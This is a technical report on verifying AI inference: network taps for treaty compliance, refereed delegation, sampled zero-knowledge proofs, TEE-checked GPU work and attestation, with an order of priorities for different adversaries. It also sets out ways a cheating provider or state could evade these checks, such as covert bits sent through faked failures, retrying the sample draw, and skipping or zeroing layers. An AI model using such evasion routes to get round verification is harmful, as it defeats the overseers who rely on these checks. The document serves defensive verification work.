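The values that replace the header fields must look random, or attackers could hijack connections. If one side chose them alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the provider's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chooses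 at random.

No processor in the device has to be trusted by both sides. A passive optical splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes sends a copy of the light to the provider, which can then confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The provider also controls a second timing device on this fibre to stop the hash processor from sending the verifier hidden messages. The verifier has its own splitter to check that the provider doesn't alter the hashes.

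The verifier stores only the hashes, while the provider keeps the full text. Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and two consecutive answers contain 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks this hash, the provider has to send both answers and their prompts to a separate facility. The facility recomputes the answers, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash with the stored one, without showing the text to the verifier.

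Each hash must cover more than a few tokens. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible one-token packet and look up which token produced each hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending about ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

Storing a cluster's output would be affordable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second with about 200 bytes of formatting around every token, would send out 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Compression or sending several tokens together would greatly reduce the amount of data.

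The network device doesn't record the batch sizes and activation hashes because they normally stay in the building. As the provider creates these logs, it should also send a hash of them through the device. Otherwise, the provider could wait for a challenge and then look for a batch size that fits the answer.

The complete device doesn't exist yet. The researchers' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Specialized hardware already does the individual tasks at that speed, and the researchers expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They leave designing the recomputation facility and physically monitoring the building to others. Specialists would also have to try to break the system before either state relied on it.

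A provider would still have some ways to send secrets out. For example, it could fake a hardware failure and encode a message in where an answer breaks off. The researchers estimate that, for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, this would carry about a thousand bits a day without making failures look unusually common. The much larger channel of 40 megabits a second would close only if the facility could recompute answers exactly.

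The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it doesn't stop the work itself. The provider could also send instructions into the building inside ordinary-looking prompts. The researchers suggest additional taps between the servers to record the data they exchange during a computation.

Network taps also don't help with undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include rerunning declared workloads. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as dangerous models need less computing. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

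### Settling a disagreement between two providers

Exact recomputation also lets a referee settle a dispute without rerunning the whole computation. In refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, the referee finds a step that they started in the same state but ended in different ones, then reruns only that step. The client can act as the referee.

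Suppose the job has a million steps and each provider can produce a hash of its state after any of them. The referee asks both for the hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, such a step must lie in the second half, and if they differ, there must be one in the first half. Each round halves the part that remains:

1,000,000 → 500,000 → 250,000 → … → 1.

Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 rounds are enough.

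*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machine learning, mainly for training but also for inference. Hashing the full state of a large model after every training step would take too long, so the providers save only occasional checkpoints. If the referee compares 100 checkpoints at a time, three rounds can narrow the dispute from a million steps to one (100³ = 1,000,000). Between rounds, each provider reruns the disputed part to produce more closely spaced checkpoints. These reruns total about 1% of the job.

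A single step of a large model may still be too much work for the referee, so Verde divides the step into operations, such as individual matrix products. Each provider sends hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. If the providers disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the earlier operation or starting weights it came from. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee obtains the inputs and recomputes that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

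Honest providers must get identical results, or the referee would treat an ordinary rounding difference as cheating. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. On an A100, RepOps made inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take 98% longer. Two providers using it would need about four times as much computing as one ordinary provider, far less than a full proof would need. But the baseline used 32-bit arithmetic, which providers rarely use for large models, so the overhead relative to normal serving would be higher. RepOps also works only with models that fit on one GPU.

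Cankaya's emulator might avoid this slowdown if both providers used the same type of GPU and recorded the same conditions. The referee would then have to emulate only the disputed operation on a CPU.

The method finds the correct result only if at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same false answer, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. If they return different false answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the one that remains. Arun and colleagues note that providers should be unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented machines in the same data centre.

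Rival states are unlikely to collude, but one might falsely accuse the other of cheating. Refereed delegation would protect an honest state, because the referee could trace the accusation to one operation and show that the accuser had computed it incorrectly. But the accuser would need the other state's weights to take part, and the referee might see some of them while recomputing the disputed operation. The accuser and the referee would both have to work inside a facility that releases the verdict but not the weights.

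## Partial cryptographic checks

A verifier can catch most cheating without checking every step of a computation if the provider must commit to all the steps before learning which ones the verifier will check. The provider runs the model, hashes the values it computed into a Merkle tree and sends the top hash. A random draw then picks some steps, and the provider reveals or proves only those. The number of steps the verifier must check depends on how much of the computation cheating would corrupt and how many attempts the provider gets.

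### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share s of the steps is bad. A random check lands on a good step with probability 1 − s, so k independent checks miss every bad step with probability

(1 − s)ᵏ.

Ten checks miss every bad step about once in a thousand times if half the steps are bad, and 60% of the time if 5% are. When the share of bad steps, s, is small, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/s checks.

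The total number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so a large model needs no more checks than a small one if the same share of steps is bad. Sampling works well against providers that cheat to save money, because they have to skip or simplify a lot of work to save much. It is weak against a provider that changes a single number to alter an answer and computes everything else honestly, because the verifier would have to check nearly all of a million steps to have a high chance of finding the one bad step.

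### Why retries matter

The formula applies only if the provider gets one attempt. In many proof systems, however, the provider derives the random choices by hashing its own commitment. If the resulting sample would expose a bad step, the provider can change something harmless, such as a random value mixed into the commitment, and hash again to get another sample. If half the steps are bad and the verifier checks 20, each attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. A provider that makes about a million attempts therefore has a 63% chance of getting a bad computation accepted.

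With Q attempts, the provider's chance of success is at most Q(1 − s)ᵏ. To keep it below ε, the verifier needs

k ≥ ln(Q/ε) / −ln(1 − s).

Song applies this formula in FlashProve-Next, which proves a sample of the steps behind an answer. The design allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service and an overall failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the work is bad, each check halves the provider's chance of escaping detection, so 64 + 40 = 104 checks would be enough. Song reserves half the permitted error for other parts of the proof, which raises the number to 105. If the provider had only one attempt, 41 checks would be enough.

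The system needs 105 checks in each of three pools, or 315 in total. The pools cover processing the prompt, generating the reply, and choosing each token. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, generating the reply takes only about 5% of the computation. With a single pool, a provider could therefore generate the whole reply with a smaller model and corrupt only about 5% of the steps in the pool.

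FlashProve-Next also has a mode that makes retries much harder. The provider sends its commitment when the reply ends. The customer or an auditor stores it, and only then releases an unpredictable seed that determines the sample. For this mode, Song allows for 2³⁰ attempts and a failure probability of 2⁻²⁰, which reduces the number of checks by about half:

| Smallest share of bad work the guarantee covers | Checks with an outside seed | Checks if the provider derives the sample |
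|---|---|---|
| 50% | 153 | 315 |
| 30% | 300 | 615 |
| 20% | 477 | 981 |
| 10% | 1,008 | 2,073 |

The computation needed to produce a proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of checks, so lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% takes 6.6 times as much computation.

An outside seed is essential when the sample is very small. Song describes another system, Lim and Yong's *Seal, then sample*, which proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 1,259 seconds. Only three of the five were chosen at random from inside the model. Without an outside seed, a provider could find a favourable sample in 12.5 milliseconds. Checking three random blocks is enough to expose the substitution of a smaller model, because that changes every block, but it would catch a single altered block less than 2% of the time.

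### Whole answers or steps within an answer

Consider again the provider that sells an 8-bit model and secretly serves 5% of requests from a 4-bit copy. An auditor picks 100 answers at random, after the provider has committed to all of them, and demands a full proof of each. The provider can't prove that the 8-bit weights produced an answer that came from the copy, so the auditor misses the cheating with probability

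0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Solberg's prover costs 6.4 cents to run on a text of 4,096 tokens, so the 100 proofs would cost $6.40 and keep one GPU busy for about two and a half hours. If the provider answers a million requests a day and proving takes 45 times as long as inference, 100 proofs a day would add less than half a per cent to its computing. However, the provider would have to serve the integer version of its model.

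Checking steps within one answer tells the auditor only about that answer. Even ten thousand checks on an honest answer would not reveal that the 4-bit copy wrote the next one. The auditor still has to look at many answers, but doesn't need to prove each of them in full. If a share p of the answers comes from the copy, and the step checks expose such an answer with probability c, an auditor who examines n answers misses the cheating with probability

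(1 − pc)ⁿ.

In Song's tests on a small model, 4-bit weights spoiled every matrix product that used them, which made up 68% of the computation by cost. With one random check per answer, c is therefore 0.68, and an auditor who examines 100 answers misses the copy 3.1% of the time. Three checks per answer raise c to 0.97 and lower the miss rate to 0.7%, almost as good as 100 full proofs. (Song compared the 4-bit weights with a 16-bit model. Against an 8-bit model, the spoiled share could be smaller.)

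### Opening one path through the model

Checking a step takes the least computation when the provider simply reveals it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol in which the provider produces no proof of the arithmetic. The verifier starts with a published commitment to the weights. The provider runs the model, keeps every activation and commits to the full record, called the trace.

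The verifier then picks a random value in the model's output. The provider opens that value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aⱼ is the chosen value, the aᵢ are its inputs, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a non-linear function. If the result matches, the verifier picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check one layer down. The path ends at the customer's request, which the provider can't alter.

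Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking scattered values instead of a path. In their experiments, related models had almost the same activations in the early layers and diverged later, so a random check in an early layer would often pass even if the wrong model had been run. A path always includes the late layers, where the models differ.

The comparison with zkLLM, the full prover from 2024, used Llama-2-7B and an RTX 3090 GPU. The proof size for zkLLM comes from its paper.

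| | Opened path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, 0.007 for each opening | 388 seconds |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Verification time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

About half of the 3.4 MB is weights, which the customer needs for the check but doesn't have. Going by the table, committing to the trace is about 67,000 times as fast as generating zkLLM's proof, but the two tests may have used texts of different lengths. The trace's tables have 64 rows, which suggests a text of 64 tokens, whereas zkLLM's published results are for 2,048. Even if this difference inflates the speedup by a factor of 32, the trace method is still about 2,000 times as fast.

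This speed comes with a much weaker guarantee. The formal argument covers only a provider that runs a model with substantially different outputs and commits to that model's real activations. The researchers tested this case by substituting the base version of Llama-2-7B for the chat version, whose weights differ from it by about 5%. On 25 texts, the recomputed values differed from the claimed ones in every block of layers, by an average of 0.013 in the first block and 0.27 in the last.

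A 4-bit copy is a harder case because its outputs are so close to the original's that the guarantee might not apply. The path check might still catch it, since in Song's tests, products computed with 4-bit weights typically had errors at least several hundred times the tolerance. The verifier would first have to measure how much values from honest runs vary between machines, and set the tolerance to allow for that variation.

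A provider can also invent a trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge one by gradient descent, adjusting made-up activations to fit the real weights. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged values never came closer than 0.37 on average. But it is easier to compute everything honestly except for one value. In a layer of N values, a random path has at most a 1/N chance of finding the altered one. For a layer of 4,096 values, as in Llama-2-7B, a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,000 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total 42 GB, about three times the size of the model in 16-bit weights. The researchers acknowledge the 1/N limit and leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

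They suggest using the protocol where the verifier can ask many questions or the provider pays a heavy penalty if caught. This makes sense for routine model substitution, which makes many values wrong in many answers. To deter a provider from altering a single value in such a layer, the penalty would have to be more than 4,000 times what the provider gains. The protocol also requires a public architecture and reveals some weights and activations with every proof, so it suits open-weight models better than closed ones.

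### A small trusted processor that checks a large GPU

Some random tests cover every entry of a result at once. Freivalds' test, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, checks a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. To test whether a matrix C returned by a GPU equals AB, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, or 50 million instead of 69 billion when n is 4,096.

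For example, with a semicolon between the rows, let

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50).

The GPU returns 51 instead of 50. If the verifier picks r = (1, 2), then Br = (17, 23) and A(Br) = (63, 143), but Cr = (63, 145). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects the result. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr would both be (19, 43), because the zero cancels the column of C that contains the error.

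An unlucky vector is rare if the verifier picks its entries from enough numbers. If an entry of C is wrong and every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies it, at most one value of the remaining entry can make that row agree. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/m if the verifier picks each entry from m possible values, and running the test k times with new vectors lowers this bound to 1/m^k. The verifier must keep the vector secret until the GPU has answered, or the GPU's operator could choose errors that cancel out.

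*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this test in a system called VeriAttn. An Intel processor with a TEE checks the GPU's work. The GPU can be any make and doesn't need a confidential mode. The customer has to trust Intel but not the GPU's maker.

Earlier designs let the GPU multiply matrices and kept non-linear functions such as softmax inside the TEE. This is slow for attention on long texts, because all the scores must be sent to the TEE and back. VeriAttn runs these functions on the GPU too and uses the TEE mainly to check the results. When a long reply needs more stored context than the GPU can hold, the TEE also computes part of the attention.

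Since even an honest GPU rounds its results, the comparison needs a tolerance. VeriAttn fills r with random numbers from a normal distribution and accepts the product if the two sides differ by no more than ε. If σ is the size of the error in the worst row, a wrong product passes with probability at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error 100 times the tolerance passes one test at most 0.8% of the time, and practically never passes ten. An error equal to the tolerance can pass ten tests about 2% of the time, and much smaller errors usually pass.

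Freivalds' test works only for linear operations, so the exponentials in softmax need a different check. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The TEE gives each score a secret whole number as a coefficient, say 3 for a score of 1 and 5 for a score of 2. The GPU should return e and e². The TEE computes

log(e³ × (e²)⁵) = 13

and compares it with 3 × 1 + 5 × 2, which is also 13. This takes one logarithm for a whole row of scores, instead of one exponential for each score.

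Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H20 GPU:

| | Speed compared with the earlier TEE–GPU design | Speed compared with the TEE alone |
|---|---|---|
| First token, after a 6,000-token prompt | 2.6 to 3.4 times | 3.1 to 5.2 times |
| Each token of a 10,000-token reply | 3.9 to 5.4 times | 2.2 to 3.2 times |

For a 6,000-token prompt, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.34 seconds to recompute them in the TEE. Each check rejected all 1,000 corrupted results and accepted all 1,000 uncorrupted ones. The researchers corrupted values by 1% or by 0.01, whichever was larger. For a value of 0.001, the change is ten times the value itself, so the test provides little evidence that the checks would catch subtler tampering.

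The comparisons leave out ordinary GPU serving, but its speed can be roughly estimated from memory speed, which mostly determines how fast text is generated. Chen and colleagues give memory speeds of 4 terabytes a second for the H20 GPU and up to 0.5 for server processors. If generation speed followed that eightfold difference, an ordinary GPU would generate long replies about 2.5 to 3.6 times as fast as VeriAttn. Part of this gap may exist because the test limited the GPU to storing 2,000 tokens of context, although it has 96 GB of memory.

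Confidential mode on a recent GPU adds only a few per cent overhead, so VeriAttn is mainly useful for GPUs without that mode or for customers who don't trust the GPU's maker. It protects the integrity of the result but doesn't stop whoever controls the GPU from reading the prompt and the weights.

Spot checks could also back up attestation. A provider might attest every answer and prove a random few, so that an operator who had stolen a chip's signing key would still risk being caught. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* proposes a design that combines attestation with spot checks, but tests it only in simulation.

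### Proving steps of the floating-point model

FlashProve-Next, a November 2026 preprint by Song, an independent researcher, attempts to apply sampling to closed models. The provider keeps its ordinary floating-point model and serving software, and commits to the weights and settings in advance. While the model runs, added code records the inputs of every matrix product and attention step. After the reply ends, a background program commits to this record and proves the sampled steps in zero knowledge.

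For each sampled step, the proof shows that the recorded output is close enough to a reference result computed from the recorded inputs. Each check starts from values the model actually used, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

Song calculates a tolerance for each output from a "rounding contract", a set of limits on how much each operation may round. A fixed tolerance would not work, because small results can have comparatively large rounding errors. Checking a whole layer as a single step would be useless, because the tolerance becomes far too large. In one small model, it was typically about 10⁸⁸ times the size of the layer's contribution.

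With the narrower checks, none of 392,928 honestly computed steps from two small models failed, although the largest error reached 99.4% of its tolerance. Later tests of about 3.8 million results from five models on newer GPUs also produced no false alarms. But the provider has to use suitable settings. With the default settings in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, errors in three quarters of the tested prompt rows in two types of matrix product exceeded the tolerance, by up to 31 times. Changing these settings reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%.

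#### What the guarantee leaves out

By design, the default guarantee doesn't cover a provider that spoils less than half of the computation in a pool or replaces less than half of the tokens. Song writes that such a provider could do this on every response and still pass. This seems too pessimistic for a provider just below the threshold, because every sampled step has to be correct. If 49% of a pool is bad, the probability that 105 checks all land on good steps is 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻³¹.

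The problem is more serious when a smaller share is bad. If 5% of one pool is bad, 105 checks miss it 0.5% of the time. A provider that derives its own samples would need about 220 attempts on average to get a set that misses it, and each new attempt may take only a few hashes. If the seed came from outside and the provider had only one attempt, 51 checks would catch the cheating 93% of the time. For cheating on this scale, preventing retries helps more than doubling the number of checks.

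This gap doesn't protect the provider with the 4-bit copy. The provider cheats on only 5% of its answers, but it computes each of those answers incorrectly from start to finish, so a proof of any one of them would fail.

A provider could also try to make bad steps look good. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros and pass the check. In Song's test, skipping every second layer this way saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the computation counted as bad. Song solves this by counting a step as bad if any step leading to it, up to three levels back, is bad. This raised the bad share to 99%. Skipping the layers also ruined the model's answers, so a real provider would be unlikely to use this particular trick.

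A more elaborate version could still work, in which the provider sets the prompt's internal values to zero from an early layer onwards so that most later steps agree with one another. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt while only 4% of the computation would count as bad. Song excludes this attack as exotic, but hasn't measured how much it would harm the answers.

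The tolerance also lets a provider skip some computation on long texts, because many earlier tokens have so little influence that ignoring them changes the result by less than the permitted rounding. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model and 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could skip 52% to 55% of the computation. Recording one more number for each attention head lowered this to 33% to 37%. These are upper limits, since a real provider would have to guess which tokens it could ignore.

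#### What was measured

Song labels each result as measured or estimated. The complete system has run only on small models.

| Test | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 315 checks, 152 tokens | Measured on a consumer GPU | 65 minutes to prove, 150 MB proof, 12 seconds to verify |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 153 checks | Measured on a workstation GPU with a newer prover | 9.5 minutes to prove, 8 MiB proof, 11 seconds to verify |
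| Qwen3-4B, 6 checks | Measured on the workstation GPU | 4.6 minutes to prove, 8 MiB proof, 7 seconds to verify |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Measured for one component, with public weights | 1.5 seconds to prove |
| Small model with 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of context | Estimated | About 3 to 7 billion values in the proof |
| Models of 70 and 400 billion parameters | Estimated for one part of the proof | 50 to 110 million values in that part |

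In another test, the prover submitted proofs for 13 dishonest or tampered computations, including one with 4-bit weights and one with skipped layers. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest computation, although each proof contained only 12 checks.

Even with sampling, the 153-check proof took about 103 times as long as the inference itself, and the earlier 315-check proof took about 1,000 times as long. Both ratios are higher than those of FlashProve and Solberg's prover, which prove every step of much larger models. FlashProve-Next must do extra work to hide which steps it sampled and to keep the architecture secret. Its overhead relative to inference should fall for larger models, since the number of checks stays the same while inference takes longer, but nobody has measured this.

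Recording the computation also slows the server. The latest version reduced the throughput of the 4-billion-parameter model by 1% for a single short request and 13% for eight long ones. Song aims to keep the cost of proving below the cost of serving, which for now means proving at most about 1% of answers. The provider would still have to record and commit to all of them.

The security argument is also incomplete. Song used Lean to check much of the mathematics, but not the link between the abstract protocol and the code that builds the proofs. The newer, faster prover lacks a complete argument that its proofs reveal nothing about the weights. A company with a closed model would want that argument before publishing any proofs.

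## Which properties to build first

The methods that take less computing depend on the chip makers or on someone who holds the weights. Full proofs need neither, but they take far more computing. What to build first therefore depends on whom the verifier distrusts and whether the weights are public.

In the table, the overhead of attestation and of committing to a record of the computation applies to every answer a server gives. The other overheads apply only to the answers or services that someone checks.

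| Method | What it can show | Whom the verifier trusts | Reference copy needed? | Added cost | Protects closed weights? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference with a hash of the weights and signed answers | A known program with known weights reported this answer | Chip makers, and whoever reviewed the program | No | 2% to 5% of throughput on well-tuned servers | Yes | On sale in parts: Tinfoil exposes the hash, Phala advertises receipts |
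| Comparing text alone | Whether the API's answers resemble the model's | Holder of the reference copy | Yes | Under a dollar per audit | Only if the holder keeps them secret | Usable now for open weights |
| Token-DiFR | Whether the model would have chosen these tokens | Holder of the reference copy | Yes | A fifth to a third of the cost of generating the answer | Only if the holder keeps them secret | Usable now for open weights at temperature zero |
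| Bit-exact recomputation | Execution integrity | Whoever reruns the request | Yes | One rerun of each sampled request | Only inside a sealed facility | Tested on NVIDIA GPUs; the network device for treaties does not exist |
| Opening one path through the model | That no substantially different model ran, if the recorded activations are real | Nobody, given cryptographic assumptions | No | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | No | Research prototype |
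| Proving sampled steps (FlashProve-Next) | That less than half of the computation was wrong | Nobody, given cryptographic assumptions | No | About 103 times the inference, for a very small model | Yes, but the security argument is incomplete | Complete only for small models |
| Full proof (FlashProve) | Execution integrity for an integer version, by default for one token | Nobody, given cryptographic assumptions | No | 72 to 94 times the inference | Yes, but not the architecture | Research code, up to 1,024 tokens |
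| Full proof (Sable) | Execution integrity for an integer version | Nobody, given cryptographic assumptions | No | 41 to 50 times the inference | No | Research code, up to 16,384 tokens |

For a closed model, attestation is the only method in the table that is cheap, protects the weights and already runs on large models.

### Published ratings and priorities

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. "Near-term" means the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration. "Requires R&D" means key parts are missing and may take five to ten years to develop. The lowest rating is "speculative".

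Vendors could offer attestation of inference inside a TEE in the near term. Ansari attributes the delay to their product decisions, since the technology exists. Google rents out confidential machines, but none of the four vendors in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offers attested inference through its API. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs both require R&D.

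Ansari assigned the ratings from research papers and vendor documents, choosing the more cautious rating when in doubt. A second rater repeated seven of the twenty ratings, picked at random. The two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven ratings are too few to put much weight on either number.

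The study's choice of vendors matters more, because it omits Tinfoil and NEAR AI, which already sell attested inference, and Cohere, which attaches a certificate to each response. Ansari also states that Anthropic does not document confidential inference, although Anthropic had published research on it in 2025. That research was not a product, so the rating still holds for the largest APIs.

The rating for proofs dates from September 2026, before Anthropic released FlashProve. Ansari describes the existing demonstrations as limited to small models, which is no longer true. Proofs still take too much computation to use on every answer, but an estimate of five to ten years now looks too long for occasional audits.

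Ansari also rated each of the twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner. Ansari rated attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits only partly effective against a deployer with the resources of a state, and the other seventeen mechanisms inadequate.

This result is a poor guide to choosing between attestation and proofs. Ansari rated attestation as if vendors had already added it to their APIs, but marked proofs down because no vendor sells them. If the cryptography is sound, a state can't forge a proof any more easily than a small company can, so the low rating reflects availability rather than strength. Ansari also considers attestation adequate against a deployer with medium resources but not against one with low resources, which is hard to explain.

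Signed tool calls have the best overall ratings, and Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning or tool calls. But the provider holds the signing key, so these signatures don't protect customers from the provider.

Other researchers set different priorities. Xia and colleagues favour cryptographic proofs because anyone can check them without trusting hardware, and because better hardware could reduce their overhead. Song prioritises closed models served in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. For international agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten want more attention to finding hidden chips. Much of the disagreement arises because these researchers worry about different kinds of cheating.

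### An order for each adversary

None of these sources ranks the methods for the four adversaries below. The rankings are inferences from the costs and weaknesses in the table, and someone who trusts chip makers more or less would rank the methods differently.

A provider that cheats to cut costs has little reason to attack a chip, and its cheating affects many answers. For an open-weight model, the first thing to build is a test with controlled random seeds, such as Token-DiFR. Testing about 180 answers would detect a provider that serves 5% of requests from a 4-bit copy, and anyone can hold the reference copy of the model. *Maverick* describes another option for open weights, in which the customer's computer checks the server's matrix multiplications. For Llama 4, whose weights are about 400 GB, the customer stores 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond the inference.

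Customers of a closed model can't use either method, so an attested hash of the weights should come first, followed by a signed record of each answer. Full proofs of a few randomly chosen answers can come later, as a check on the hardware.

When an administrator is compromised, the company is honest but an employee, or a hacker with an employee's password, is not. The company itself wants to know what its servers are running. Attestation with a hash of the weights should again come first, on machines that allow no remote login and accept only software that several people have approved. A separate team should then rerun a random sample of answers, which can catch an attacker who has broken into the serving program without changing its measurement. The company already has the weights, so it doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof to check itself. Statistical tests are less useful in this case because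 an administrator might alter only one customer's answers.

An operator with physical access might extract a chip's signing key and forge its reports. The first check should therefore run on hardware the operator doesn't control. A model company that rents servers can rerun a sample of answers on its own machines and use attestation as a second layer.

If the provider owns the building, someone else has to rerun the inference, and few providers would give them closed weights. The provider could instead put an attested checking machine in an auditor's building. The provider could then no longer tamper with the machine, but the auditor could try to extract the weights. The alternative is a full proof of a random sample. For closed weights, this currently requires FlashProve, which is limited to texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

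A rival state first needs to find the chips, because even a perfect proof about declared work can't be used to detect an undeclared data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had located facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement.

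Recording the traffic in and out of declared sites comes next, then bit-exact recomputation of a sample. Cankaya notes that a verifier could also check a declared result with a zero-knowledge proof. This would remove the need for the facility that the two states must share for recomputation, but only if the prover could handle the models and text lengths they use. Attestation comes last because the state under inspection controls the buildings and may also distrust the chips.

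### Starting with attestation or with proofs

The main argument for starting with attestation is that it is available and adds little overhead. However, the available attestation mostly covers software. A provider that buys confidential GPUs still has to add a hash of the weights and a signed record of each answer before customers can tell which model they are using. This is ordinary software work, and it remains useful if the provider later adopts recomputation or proofs, since both need a fixed set of weights and a fixed record of the exchange.

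Attestation also has to cover every server that can answer a request. If a provider also uses chips that confidential-GPU attestation doesn't cover, such as Google's TPUs, it can use those chips for the requests it wants to cheat on. Customers should treat an answer without valid evidence as unverified, even if most of the service's answers pass.

With those additions, attestation is a good starting point against a cost-cutting provider or a compromised administrator, but a bad one against the other two adversaries, who may control the hardware or refuse to trust it.

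The argument for starting with proofs is that a single hardware flaw can undermine trust in a whole generation of chips, and collecting more attestations from those chips doesn't help. Also, once an attacker may have had a signing key, nobody can tell earlier genuine reports from forged ones by checking the signatures.

Proof systems can also fail everywhere at once. A missing check in the verifier could let every dishonest provider pass. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) describe a more specific risk in their prototype, which proves a random sample of a model's blocks. The proofs rely on public parameters that the test software generates locally, and whoever generates them may know a secret that lets them forge proofs. A real service would need parameters from a trustworthy public procedure. Hash-based provers such as Sable don't have this problem.

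An error in a verifier program is easier to recover from than a stolen key, because anyone who kept the old proofs can check them again with a corrected program. If the proofs left out something important, the provider must have kept the original records to produce better ones.

This argument supports proving a small sample early, but not making proofs the main defence. A hundred proofs a day from a prover like Sable would cost only a few dollars. The greater expense is serving an integer version of the model so that the answers can be proved. A company might also prefer to wait for better provers. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account from the research organization FAR.AI, calls real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years".

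### Committing now and proving later

A third approach postpones most of the cost. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and settings, signs a record of each answer and keeps the data needed to prove it. It later proves only the answers that a customer disputes or an auditor selects. Proving time per parameter and token has fallen about fiftyfold in two years, so an answer from 2026 may cost much less to prove in 2028.

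As with spot checks, the provider has to commit before anyone knows which answers will be checked. Lim and Yong add that each request must have only one commitment, or the provider could prepare several and choose the most convenient one later. If the customer receives a signed commitment with the answer, the provider can't replace that commitment.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditing system that works this way over a short period. The provider publishes a hash of its model when it starts the service. For each request, it records the model's scores at every choice of token and returns a commitment to them with the answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, then identifies itself and demands a proof as soon as the answer arrives. The provider therefore has to keep its records only briefly, but a customer might not dispute an answer for months.

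#### What the provider has to store

The amount of data the provider needs depends on whether it can repeat the computation exactly. If it can, it needs only the text, random seed, hidden prompt and settings, plus the batch sizes if these affect rounding. At four bytes per token, the text of a 4,096-token exchange takes up about 16 kilobytes.

If it can't, it has to keep activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 4,096 activations in 16-bit numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. Storing one list for each of the model's 32 layers takes 262 kilobytes per token, or 1.1 gigabytes for the same exchange. A million exchanges a day would need more than a petabyte of new storage each day. Proving individual steps would need several times as much storage, since each layer has several steps.

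Anchuri and colleagues could open values almost instantly because the trace was still in the GPU's memory. If a dispute arose months later, the provider would have to load the trace from storage or recreate it exactly.

In a test of one component with Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song reduced the retained buffers from 25.9 GiB to 135 MiB, although committing still took 45 seconds. In a 20-turn conversation with a smaller model, storing repeated context only once reduced the captured data by a factor of 10.5.

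The provider must also keep every version of the weights it has served. Song's proofs use an encoded copy that takes up about 64 bytes per parameter, or 26 terabytes for a 400-billion-parameter model. The provider could delete the encoded copy and rebuild it from the weights when a dispute arises.

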